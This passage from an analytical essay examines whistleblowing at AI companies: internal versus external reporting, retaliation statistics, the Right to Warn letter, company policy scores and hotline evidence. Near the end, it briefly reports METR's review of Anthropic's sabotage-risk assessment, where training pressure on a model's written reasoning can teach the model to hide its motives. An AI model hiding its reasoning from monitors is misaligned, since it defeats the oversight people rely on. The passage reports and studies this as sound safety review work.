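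*Digital Realty* has limited relevance to the engineer, however, because it interprets a securities law. A missing biological-weapons test becomes a securities matter only in special circumstances, such as when the company told investors that it had run the test. California's general statute and SB 53 both protect certain internal reports, so an engineer they cover doesn't need to go to an authority first to be protected. An engineer in a state without such laws has more reason to ask a lawyer whether reporting externally would protect them.

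For a missing test, the second rule with a short deadline seems best. The engineer could report it internally on Monday, ask for an answer by Wednesday, and go to the attorney general on Thursday if nobody has given one. If the only people available to receive the report approved the release, or someone has started deleting files, the engineer should report both internally and to the attorney general on Monday.

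### Whether internal reporters face more retaliation

Some advocates go further and advise against using internal channels at all. The National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblowers Should Avoid Internal Reporting Channels* tells people to consult a whistleblower lawyer before disclosing anything internally. It warns that companies can identify a reporter from the content of a complaint, and that the law often doesn't protect internal reports. One of its examples is Sherron Watkins, who raised concerns about accounting at the energy company Enron. Enron planned to fire her, and could legally have done so at the time.

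Calling a lawyer first is good advice for a serious report, and an hour's call need not delay the engineer much. The stronger advice, to avoid the company's channels, depends partly on whether people who use them suffer more retaliation. In its December 2025 article on Anthropic's policy, AIWI said that 75% of insiders in successful SEC cases in 2021 reported internally first, and that 95% of retaliation cases "documented by the SEC" involved people who had done so.

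Taken together, these figures seem alarming. If a share *b* of all reporters report internally, and they account for a share *s* of retaliation cases, then the rate of retaliation among them, divided by the rate among other reporters, is

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

If *s* = 95% and *b* = 75%, the ratio is 19 / 3, or about 6.3, so internal reporters would suffer retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight outside. But the two percentages come from different groups of people, and neither measures the quantity it stands for in the formula.

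#### Where the 95% comes from

The 95% figure appears to come from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. The paper covers reported legal decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, not SEC records of retaliation. The whistleblower won on the merits in 19 cases. Eighteen of the 19 (95%) had suffered retaliation solely for reporting internally, and one for reporting both internally and externally.

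A larger set of 102 cases included claims that had not been decided on the merits. In that set, 91% of the whistleblowers alleged retaliation solely for an internal report, 5% solely for an external one and 4% for both. The first and last groups also add up to 95%, so the 95% figure could have come from either set.

Nineteen cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 74% to almost 100%, which only just includes the 75% that AIWI used for comparison. They weren't, because most people who suffer retaliation never get as far as a published ruling. Kohn and colleagues sorted the cases by which report led to the retaliation, so someone who was fired for an internal report and then went to the SEC would count as an internal case. This makes sense for studying the law, but it attributes most of the retaliation to the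 first report an employee makes, which is usually internal.

#### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's annual report for fiscal year 2021, when the agency gave awards to 108 people. About 60% were current or former insiders of the organization they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally before telling the SEC, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. The figure therefore covers about 50 people, some of whom may not have reported internally.

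Results were similar in other years. About 80% of award recipients in 2016 had reported internally first, according to data that Vanatko cites from the Supreme Court case. Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals* (2024), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, puts the share at nearly 83% for insiders who received awards from 2012 to 2017. The lawyers see this as evidence that people usually go to the government because an internal program failed them, rather than to collect a reward.

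Everyone in these figures eventually went to the SEC and won an award. They leave out people who told only their company, whether it fixed the problem, ignored them or fired them. Those people are probably far more numerous, so the true value of *b* is probably well above 75%. That changes the result a great deal:

| Assumed share of all reporters who report internally | Rate of retaliation among them, compared with other reporters |
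|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
| 83% | 3.9 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

Kohn and colleagues state that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation, but they counted only cases of retaliation, and a rate also requires the number of people who reported without retaliation. If 95% of all reporters report internally, internal reporters would make up 95% of retaliation cases even if the choice of route made no difference. Bloomberg Law cites a 2023 survey in which almost half of employees who reported misconduct internally said they had experienced retaliation. That rate is worrying, but it comes without a matching figure for people who reported externally.

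Even if people who report externally do face less retaliation, part of the reason may be anonymity, because an employer can't punish a reporter it doesn't know about. Dodd-Frank allows people to report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, while someone who complains to a manager is known from the start. An anonymous internal report could offer some of the same protection, though less in a team of eight, where the reporter would be easier to identify.

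The people who publicize these figures also have an interest in the outcome. Kohn is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and he chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center. His advice may still be right, and he has seen many more of these disputes than most people, but he has probably seen few cases in which managers thanked the employee and fixed the problem. In January 2026, AIWI cited the research more accurately, as covering cases under federal whistleblower laws, and drew the weaker conclusion that internal reporting "may actually increase" the risk. The data are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it.

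### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

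The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They also objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
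2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the same three recipients or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

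The fourth principle is the most controversial, but the letter limits it. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, the signatories wanted people to remain free to go to the public. Their position differs from an internal-first rule because the process they proposed would reach regulators and an independent organization as well as the board.

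OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond. Since then, companies have made the most progress on the first principle, with OpenAI and Anthropic giving up most uses of non-disparagement clauses.

Both companies have adopted only part of the letter's second request. Each has an anonymous hotline, but neither sends reports to regulators or an independent organization, and former employees have less access than the letter requested.

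On the third principle, OpenAI promises to protect good-faith debate inside the company and reports to authorities, but it makes no similar promise about reports to the public, except in its appendix for the European Union. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses helps people who want to criticize it publicly, but doesn't release them from keeping its secrets. Neither company has publicly adopted the fourth principle. That is understandable, because an employee who wrongly decides that other processes have failed could publish something dangerous. A company could reduce that risk by letting an independent organization decide whether those processes have failed.

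### Advice from outside experts

The engineer may not know whether the missing test matters enough to report. Asking a colleague could expose the engineer. Sending documents to a friend at another organization could lead to dismissal, as Aschenbrenner and Balesni say happened to them. Some services try to provide outside advice without either risk.

Third Opinion, run by AIWI, lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts about a concern through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The engineer might ask whether results from an older model can replace a biological-weapons test on a newer one that is much better at using laboratory software. An expert could answer without learning which company had skipped the test.

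This works best for questions about general technical practice. An expert can explain why a result from an older model might mislead, but can't tell whether someone ran the test and saved the results elsewhere. The more the answer depends on the model's details, the harder it is to get useful advice without revealing a secret. A very specific question can also identify the company if only one developer is about to release such a model.

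The engineer can ask a lawyer which laws cover the report, what the employment contract and equity agreement allow, and how to keep a lawful record of events. Unlike a company lawyer, the engineer's own lawyer represents the engineer, who controls any privilege over their conversations. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with nonprofits and with lawyers who work without charge, and AIWI also helps people find grants for their defense. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

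Companies could make it safer for employees to seek such advice. OpenAI's policy forbids unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties, so an employee who asks an outside expert a question in carefully general terms has to guess whether the company would object. A written exception for approved advisers, with examples of what staff may tell them, would remove much of that doubt. The company would also be more likely to receive a well-founded report, because the engineer could first ask a biologist whether the missing test was likely to matter.

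## Publication and outside assessment of company policies

An engineer choosing between the company's channel and the attorney general's needs to know what the company promises. Looking that up at work can feel risky. One employee quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. If the policy is on a public website, staff can read it at home, and job applicants can compare it with other companies' policies before they sign a contract. No frontier AI company had published such a policy before October 2024.

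### Who has published

OpenAI was the first to publish its internal reporting policy, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies. *Call on AI Companies*, the post announcing the campaign, noted that five of the six developers it addressed (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI) had not published theirs. About 35 organizations and academics signed the call, including Transparency International, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Future of Life Institute.

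Anthropic published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. AIWI welcomed it as the first such policy to appear without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. This slightly overstates the lack of regulatory pressure, since SB 53 was about to require an anonymous channel, though the law doesn't require companies to publish their policies. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised policy in January 2026, expanded from 3 pages to 13. Anthropic revised its policy in February and announced the new version in March.

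The Information suggested that these moves could put pressure on other AI companies to follow. By June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index, the other four developers had still published only fragments:

- Google DeepMind relied on Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation.
- Meta had published its harassment policy and a link to its hotline, but kept its general Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal. Under the protocol it was developing for AI risks, reports would end up with an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.
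- xAI had published little more than the sentence in its risk framework about reports to government agencies.
- Mistral, a French developer, stated that it had a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but described the channel as one for users.

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring companies to publish their whistleblower policies. It gives posting the policy on the company's website as an example of how to make it readily available to workers. Google and xAI have signed the chapter containing this example, but it doesn't require them to use a public website, and posting the policy on an internal network would also reach workers.

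AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent his organization a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered the company support before and after the launch. The campaign included asking the company's employees whether they supported such channels. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

Without the letter, outsiders can't tell whether the company objected to publication itself or only to AIWI contacting its staff. Koch's discretion may help the negotiations, but the company's own employees would probably want to know about the letter. AIWI itself advises insiders to look at how their employer has treated people who raised concerns.

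### Whether publication is worth the trouble

AIWI argues that outsiders can find gaps in a policy that insiders would miss. An engineer reading a promise of confidentiality may not notice that it lacks a rule about who can see the reporter's name, whereas a whistleblower lawyer would look for one. AIWI also says it has good reason to believe that several AI companies' policies violate the EU's whistleblowing directive, though it offered the details only privately. It says these policies contain procedures rather than trade secrets, so publishing them should take little work.

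In a public discussion in 2024, before Anthropic had published its reporting policy, one of its employees questioned the value of publishing. The employee argued that a PDF means little compared with whether the company upholds the policy and expects staff to consider using it. The employee added that people would have to spend time reviewing an internal document before its release, and that a reader might seize on a misinterpretation. The critic who had asked for more detail partly agreed, saying that a company could publish a good policy and still run a bad system, and that companies get too little credit for good policies to make up for hostile readings of them. Another participant doubted that hostile readings would do much harm beyond a few unkind comments.

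Anthropic's noncompliance policy was then two pages long, so the burden of review is a weak objection in this case. The objection about proof is stronger, but a document can reveal flaws in a system even if it can't prove that the system works. After Anthropic published the policy, anyone could see that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the president. About two months later, the company let staff choose among senior leaders for such complaints. It may have already planned the change, but publication at least allowed outsiders to raise the issue.

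The critic also proposed a compromise in which the company would show its policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on it. The participant who had played down hostile readings liked the idea. It would suit a policy that contains sensitive details, such as how investigators get access to secure systems. For most policies, publication is simpler and lets readers check the auditor's judgment. But an auditor who could also read the case files would learn something that readers can't learn from any published policy.

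Publication also lets people compare versions of a policy. Anyone who reads both of OpenAI's policies can see that the 2026 version omits the earlier rule against identifying anonymous reporters. If Google DeepMind dropped a similar rule from an internal policy, only its staff could notice.

### AIWI's levels and its review of OpenAI

AIWI grades companies on how much they disclose, without judging whether the underlying system is any good. It uses three levels:

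- **Level 0:** The company states that it has a policy and gives a contact address.
- **Level 1:** The company publishes the policy, including who can report, what they can report, how it investigates and how it protects them.
- **Level 2:** The company publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, the share that are anonymous and the number of reporters who later left.

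AIWI's description of Level 1 also mentions appeals and a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights. OpenAI's policy offers no appeal and creates no such rights, yet AIWI puts the company at Level 1, so these items are evidently examples rather than requirements. A company can therefore reach Level 1 with a policy that gives the engineer no remedy.

No AI company has reached Level 2, although AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic seemed closest in December 2025. In its new policy, it promised to "measure and verify compliance" through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. In the RSP then in force, it also promised to publish information periodically on internal reports, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

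AIWI also assessed the content of OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts, including the scholar who led the work on ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI found that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. Those three concerned the Compliance team's central role, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines. AIWI judged the first two only partly resolved. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations, so the total of eight does not measure AIWI's influence on the policy.

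AIWI also listed four measures that it says SB 53 requires and that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly promise. SB 53 clearly requires two of them, monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The other two are less convincing. AIWI describes an annual notice to employees that must be "displayed at all times", but this merges the statute's two alternatives, a permanent posted notice and a yearly written one. It also lists a separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders, which would be a good idea but isn't required by SB 53.

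AIWI called this review preliminary and promised a fuller one. The review focuses on improvements and remaining gaps, and doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped the rule against identifying anonymous reporters. Losing that rule could matter more to an engineer in a team of eight than several of the improvements.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute rates the content of policies on 29 items, scoring each item from 0 to 10. It took most of the items from ISO 37002, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU directive, and added four about AI safety. Of the other 25, eight are about reporting channels and coverage, seven about protection from retaliation and similar safeguards, five about investigations, and five about management of the system.

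The published figures show that the institute averages the items in each group, then averages the five group scores. Each item in a group of *n* therefore contributes 1/(5*n*) of the total. An item about AI safety counts for 5% and one about reporting channels for 2.5%. Anthropic's group averages in July 2026 were 8.25, 7, 3, 0 and 10, for an overall score of 28.25 / 5, or about 5.7.

The Future of Life Institute first published these scores in the summer of 2025, and the Future of Life Institute updated them that winter:

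| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top four companies all score higher than in 2025, but publication accounts for little of the increase. Anthropic gained more than two points before it published its policy, which suggests that its survey answers raised the score. Publishing the policy then raised its accessibility mark from 0 to 10, but that item is worth only a quarter of a point in the overall average.

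#### Missing information counts as zero

The institute gives no points where it has no information. This encourages companies to disclose, but a company can score low either because its system is bad or because it has disclosed little about it. xAI earned points on only eight of the 29 items in July 2026. If it deserved full marks on the other 21, its average would be about 8.8. The published score of 1.0 is good evidence that xAI discloses little, but almost no evidence of how good its channel is.

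A score of zero can be misleading even when a company publishes its policy. All nine companies scored zero for a secure system for documenting cases, but the vendors behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's hotlines sell systems that store reports and restrict who can read them. The companies have probably not described how long they keep records or who can audit them.

All nine also scored zero on measuring effectiveness and on independent certification. The first is a serious gap. To earn points, a company has to track such things as outcomes, delays, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction, and without that information its directors can't tell whether the channel works. Certification matters less. When the institute scored ISO 37002 for comparison in 2025, it gave the standard only 3 out of 10 on certification.

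Anthropic's zeros are strange because in summer 2025 the institute gave it 7 for measuring effectiveness and 8 for certification. Both scores had fallen to zero by winter, although the same version of the RSP was in force, and they were still zero in July 2026, after Anthropic had published a policy promising monitoring and outside reviews. A general promise may not deserve a 7, but it is hard to see why Anthropic scored higher before publishing it than after.

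#### Survey answers and published policies

The institute scores Google DeepMind on its survey answers because the company has no public policy to check them against. In 2026 the company answered only that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet its average score rose by 0.7. OpenAI's average rose by 0.6 after OpenAI added ten pages to its policy. The institute raised Google DeepMind's marks from 2 to 8 for confidentiality, from 0 to 8 for protecting the people who handle reports, and from 0 to 5 for appeals. If nothing changed at Google DeepMind, the institute must have judged the same evidence differently.

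Scoring published and unpublished policies together also puts the companies that publish at a disadvantage. Readers can see that OpenAI's policy provides no appeal, and the institute gave it a zero on that item. Google got 5 on the same item for a procedure that no outsider can read. The institute rewards publication under a separate indicator, but that doesn't make the quality scores more comparable.

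Meta's rise from 2.2 to 4.7 calls for similar caution. Meta went from zero on all four AI items to full marks on three, including the item on protection for reports that the company has violated its safety framework. But at the time, Meta was still developing its protocol for such reports.

#### Doubtful marks for individual items

In July 2026, the institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous reporting that lets the reporter and investigators exchange messages. It had given OpenAI 10 in both 2025 editions, and AIWI had listed this feature among the strengths of the 2024 policy. OpenAI still runs the same hotline. Google and Meta also fell from 10 to 0 on this item, so the institute may have changed its standard or made an error. Restoring OpenAI's 10 would raise the company's average from 5.4 to 5.6.

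The marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives look equally doubtful. OpenAI got 10, though AIWI had found no separate process for such complaints in the same policy. Anthropic got 0, although it promises that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer will go to at least one board member. It had scored 7 on this item in the winter, before it made that promise.

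OpenAI also got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Those deadlines apply only to its misconduct procedure, so they might not cover a report about the engineer's missing test. OpenAI's mark for confidentiality stayed at 10 even though the policy no longer included its rule against identifying anonymous reporters.

The table also contains an arithmetical error. Google scored 10 on all four AI items, but the table gives Google's average for that group as 9, which was its average in the previous edition. With the correct figure, Google's overall score would be about 5.8, putting it ahead of Anthropic.

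These errors are large compared with the gaps between the top three companies, so their ranking means very little. The index is more reliable as a checklist. The engineer could use its 29 items to find what an employer's policy leaves out, such as monitoring for retaliation, and ask about it before taking the job.

The institute's seven expert reviewers graded each company on governance and accountability as a whole, using the whistleblowing scores along with evidence on company structure and reporting culture. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The reviewers apparently didn't follow the whistleblowing averages closely, since Google's average for its policy was almost the same as Anthropic's.

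The institute and AIWI are also not fully independent of each other. The institute signed AIWI's call for publication, and AIWI used the institute's data to check OpenAI's claims and recommended the institute's scoring framework to readers. Both think companies should disclose more, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent groups would be.

### What is known about actual use

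No AI company has published how many reports its channel receives. The closest available figure is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examines Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models, acting by themselves, would do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about that assessment or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or its measures against them.

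This is probably what AIWI meant when it wrote that Anthropic had informally shared information about the channel's use in a review with METR. Anthropic's answer doesn't count all reports. It would exclude a complaint about a missing biological-weapons test, and might exclude one that the company had treated as a general worry instead of noncompliance.

METR could do little to check Anthropic's answer. It asked to interview employees to test some of the company's other statements. By the time of publication it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. Even if an employee knew of no reports, some could still have been made, because a good channel keeps reports confidential from most colleagues.

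Even an accurate count of zero reports would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Suppose staff had noticed three reportable problems, and each had a 20% chance of leading to a report. The chance of no reports would be 0.8³, or about 51%, compared with 100% if there were no problems. Learning that there were no reports should therefore only roughly double the odds that there were no problems.

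The same review describes a problem that came to light through an outsider's question. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its model writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. This wasn't necessarily a breach of the RSP, but METR's question led Anthropic to correct a mistaken belief about safety at a time when it had received no relevant reports.

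AIWI has separately examined six publicly named AI whistleblowers. All six first tried to raise their concerns internally and later went outside the company, and each case led to some change there. This pattern partly reflects which cases become public, and "internal channels" can also mean a conversation with a manager, so the six cases provide little evidence about hotlines.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

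AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on the reporting process, which would discourage anyone already considering a report.

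AIWI hasn't said how many people it interviewed or what it counts as a large share. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organization are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews are better evidence of why some staff keep quiet than of how many do. The interviews weren't all negative, and they left AIWI with an "okay" impression of at least one company's system.

A larger survey could give better estimates. AIWI worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous questionnaire for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. AIWI plans to publish a report.

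The survey's protections for respondents will limit what it can show. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI has said it won't compare or rank companies. If 40% of respondents didn't know where to report, readers couldn't tell whether the problem was spread evenly or concentrated at one company. AIWI also has to keep out impostors without learning who anyone is, so the survey includes questions that only lab employees should be able to answer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. That inconsistency could put off cautious employees, whose answers would be especially useful.

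Companies could run such surveys more easily, because they have a list of their staff and can calculate a response rate. The Future of Life Institute's standard of good practice is an anonymized survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company-wide average could still hide a problem in a small group. If 95% of 1,000 employees agreed but only two of the eight people on the biological-weapons team did, the company would meet the standard even though most of the people able to notice the missing test would be afraid to report it.

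## Evidence on whether corporate hotlines work

AI companies publish almost nothing about the reports they receive, so the evidence on hotlines comes mostly from banks, retailers, hospitals and manufacturers. A hotline can be judged by whether staff use it, whether their reports are true, whether the company fixes the problems they report, or whether less harm results. It can succeed on some of these measures and fail on others. For example, if an engineer reports a missing test and an investigator confirms it three weeks after the release, the hotline has produced a true report, but the model still shipped untested.

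### How often staff report, and how often they are right

The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, the vendor for Anthropic's hotline. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record for the series. The middle 80% of organizations ranged from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees.

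Much of that spread depends on what organizations count. Those that log only web and telephone reports had a median of 1.06, while those that also log emails, letters and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36. The rate also varies by location. NAVEX (2025) put it at 0.67 for organizations based in Europe in 2024, up from 0.49 a year earlier, and found that North American organizations received more than twice Europe's volume.

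These figures probably overstate how much people use hotlines, because NAVEX leaves out organizations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 200 employees, for example, is included only if it receives at least five reports per 100 employees. This helps explain why the median is above 3 reports per 100 employees for organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees, but about 1 for those with 2,500 to 5,999. NAVEX also sells hotlines, and its data cover only its own customers.

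NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if the investigation found it at least partly correct. The median organization substantiated 44% of its reports in 2025. This rate excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information, so reports too vague to investigate don't lower it.

The type of allegation makes a large difference, as these figures for all of NAVEX's reports together show:

| Type of allegation | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
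|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 4.6% | 41% | 45% |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.3% | 29% | 46% |
| Workplace health and safety | 6.6% | 30% | 64% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 18% | 69% |
| Data privacy | 5.3% | 8% | 74% |

Investigators tend to substantiate allegations more often when they can check them against a record or a physical object. They substantiate retaliation claims least often, probably because they have to establish why a manager acted. If AI safety reports follow this pattern, a report that a test is missing should be among the easier ones to substantiate, and a later complaint that a manager punished the engineer for reporting it should be among the hardest.

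### Test inquiries at large American companies

A hotline that looks good in a staff handbook may not work when someone uses it. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested this by contacting the hotlines of large companies himself. The figures below come from *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), a draft of his article *Paper Versus Practice*, which the *Journal of Accounting Research* published in 2020.

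Soltes drew a random sample of 250 companies from 685 large and medium-sized American firms. He called their hotlines, followed their web links and emailed some of them. He couldn't test 19 companies, for instance because they kept the contact details on an internal network. At 49 of the other 231, or 21%, he met at least one obstacle.

Web pages accounted for 43 of the 53 obstacles. The most common was a link to the vendor's general website, where visitors could not find the right company's form. Soltes also found dead pages, email addresses that bounced messages, and disconnected telephone lines. Sixteen obstacles were of kinds he considered serious enough to prevent reporting by that route, though a company with a dead web page might still have had a working telephone line.

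Two hotlines failed in ways that would have exposed a reporter's identity. One company's supposedly anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from accounts the company could identify. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

Soltes then submitted up to four inquiries to each company that took them online or by email. Each described a situation and asked what to do:

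- A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for a child's school, and may later vote on zoning that affects the company.
- A supervisor asks staff to hold back invoices.
- A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's account to colleagues who drink with the client, which disadvantages an employee who abstains for religious reasons.

Companies failed to answer 64 of the 638 inquiries (10%) within two weeks. When they did reply, the first personal response took 4.7 days on average. Soltes concluded that the common suspicion that companies ignore their hotlines is exaggerated.

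The content of the answers is less reassuring. Most companies wanted more details about the parking lot, but 46 gave a definite answer at once. Of those, slightly more than half approved the request and the rest refused it, although all had read the same facts. In the invoice inquiry, the chance that a company called the matter serious was about 4% if nobody signed the response and 18% if a named person did.

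Soltes tested whether companies respond to reports, and responding is easier than fixing a problem. He didn't answer the companies' follow-up questions, so he couldn't see how an investigation would have ended. He also chose larger companies, which are more likely to have a compliance department.

A hotline can do well by the usual measures of use and accuracy even when the company fails to act on its reports. Soltes quotes the example of the home-security company ADT, whose ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. According to ADT's forensic audit manager, nobody adequately investigated the reports that gave enough information to act on until 2014. Investigators later found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft, which cost ADT over $100,000. The manager estimated that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

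### Fraud losses with and without a hotline

Fraud offers a way to measure harm, because investigators can often estimate the company's losses. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that employees committed against their own organizations. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories.

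Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source at 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers and vendors. This is good evidence that people inside and around a company notice frauds its auditors miss, but weaker evidence for hotlines in particular, because many people who report fraud don't use a formal channel. Of those who didn't, 32% went first to their direct supervisor.

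Organizations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without. They also found the fraud after about a year instead of 17 months. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), the median loss without a hotline was twice as high as with one, so the gap has narrowed.

Hotlines may not account for the $50,000 difference in median losses. In the same survey, ACFE compared organizations with and without each of 18 anti-fraud measures, and median losses were lower with every one. Employee support programs, which do little to detect theft, were associated with 36% lower losses, compared with 33% for hotlines. Well-run organizations probably have both, along with other habits that limit fraud. When ACFE asked examiners for the main weakness that had allowed each fraud, fewer than 1% named the lack of a reporting mechanism.

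The way ACFE collects cases could also produce a gap. It asks each member for the largest fraud they investigated in the period, and accepts only completed investigations in which the member was reasonably sure who did it. It could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. Undiscovered frauds can't appear at all, a problem that ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) acknowledges in its own loss estimates.

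Suppose five companies without hotlines each suffer one fraud, with losses of $50,000, $60,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000. The two smallest go unnoticed, so examiners report three cases with a median loss of $150,000. Five other companies suffer identical frauds but have hotlines, which expose all five, so their median is $100,000. The hotlines helped by exposing two more frauds, but the $50,000 difference in medians doesn't measure money saved.

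In ACFE's survey, employees trained to recognize fraud were about 1.2 times as likely as untrained employees to submit a tip that exposed fraud. ACFE wrongly states that they were more than twice as likely. Among employees who submitted such tips, 71% had received training, but 67% of all the organizations surveyed provided it. Telling staff what to look for may still bring a company more reports about its safety framework, but this survey is weak evidence that it would make much difference.

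Organizations punished owners and executives less often than ordinary employees for confirmed fraud. They dismissed 75% of the employees but only 52% of the owners and executives, and 12% of the owners and executives received no punishment, compared with 2% of employees. The difference in dismissals may be partly because some owners are hard to remove from their own companies, but staff still have some reason to expect that reporting an executive will achieve less than reporting a colleague.

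### Whether more reports mean a healthier company

Professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether companies that receive more internal reports get into more legal trouble. They used records from NAVEX that did not include names or the text of any report. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes a first version of the results, covering more than 900 public companies.

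They measured how actively each company's staff used its system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with the lawsuits the company faced afterwards. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use. If use followed a bell curve, that would be the difference between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than about five in six other companies do.

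| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The analysis later grew to cover nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 companies, according to Pelletier (2019) in *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Stubben and Welch published it in 2020. U4, an anti-corruption research center, summarizes the published finding as fewer and smaller government fines and fewer lawsuits.

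The result makes sense because the number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and how willing its staff are to report them. Suppose one company has 100 problems and staff report 10% of them, while another has 60 and staff report 30%. The second company receives 18 reports and the first only 10, although the first has more problems. Welch told the law firm Constantine Cannon that companies with more internal reports are "soliciting more".

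A company can lower its number of hotline reports without solving any problems. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* says that many compliance officers described leadership teams whose goal was to have no reports, and points out that a company can achieve this by not telling staff about the hotline.

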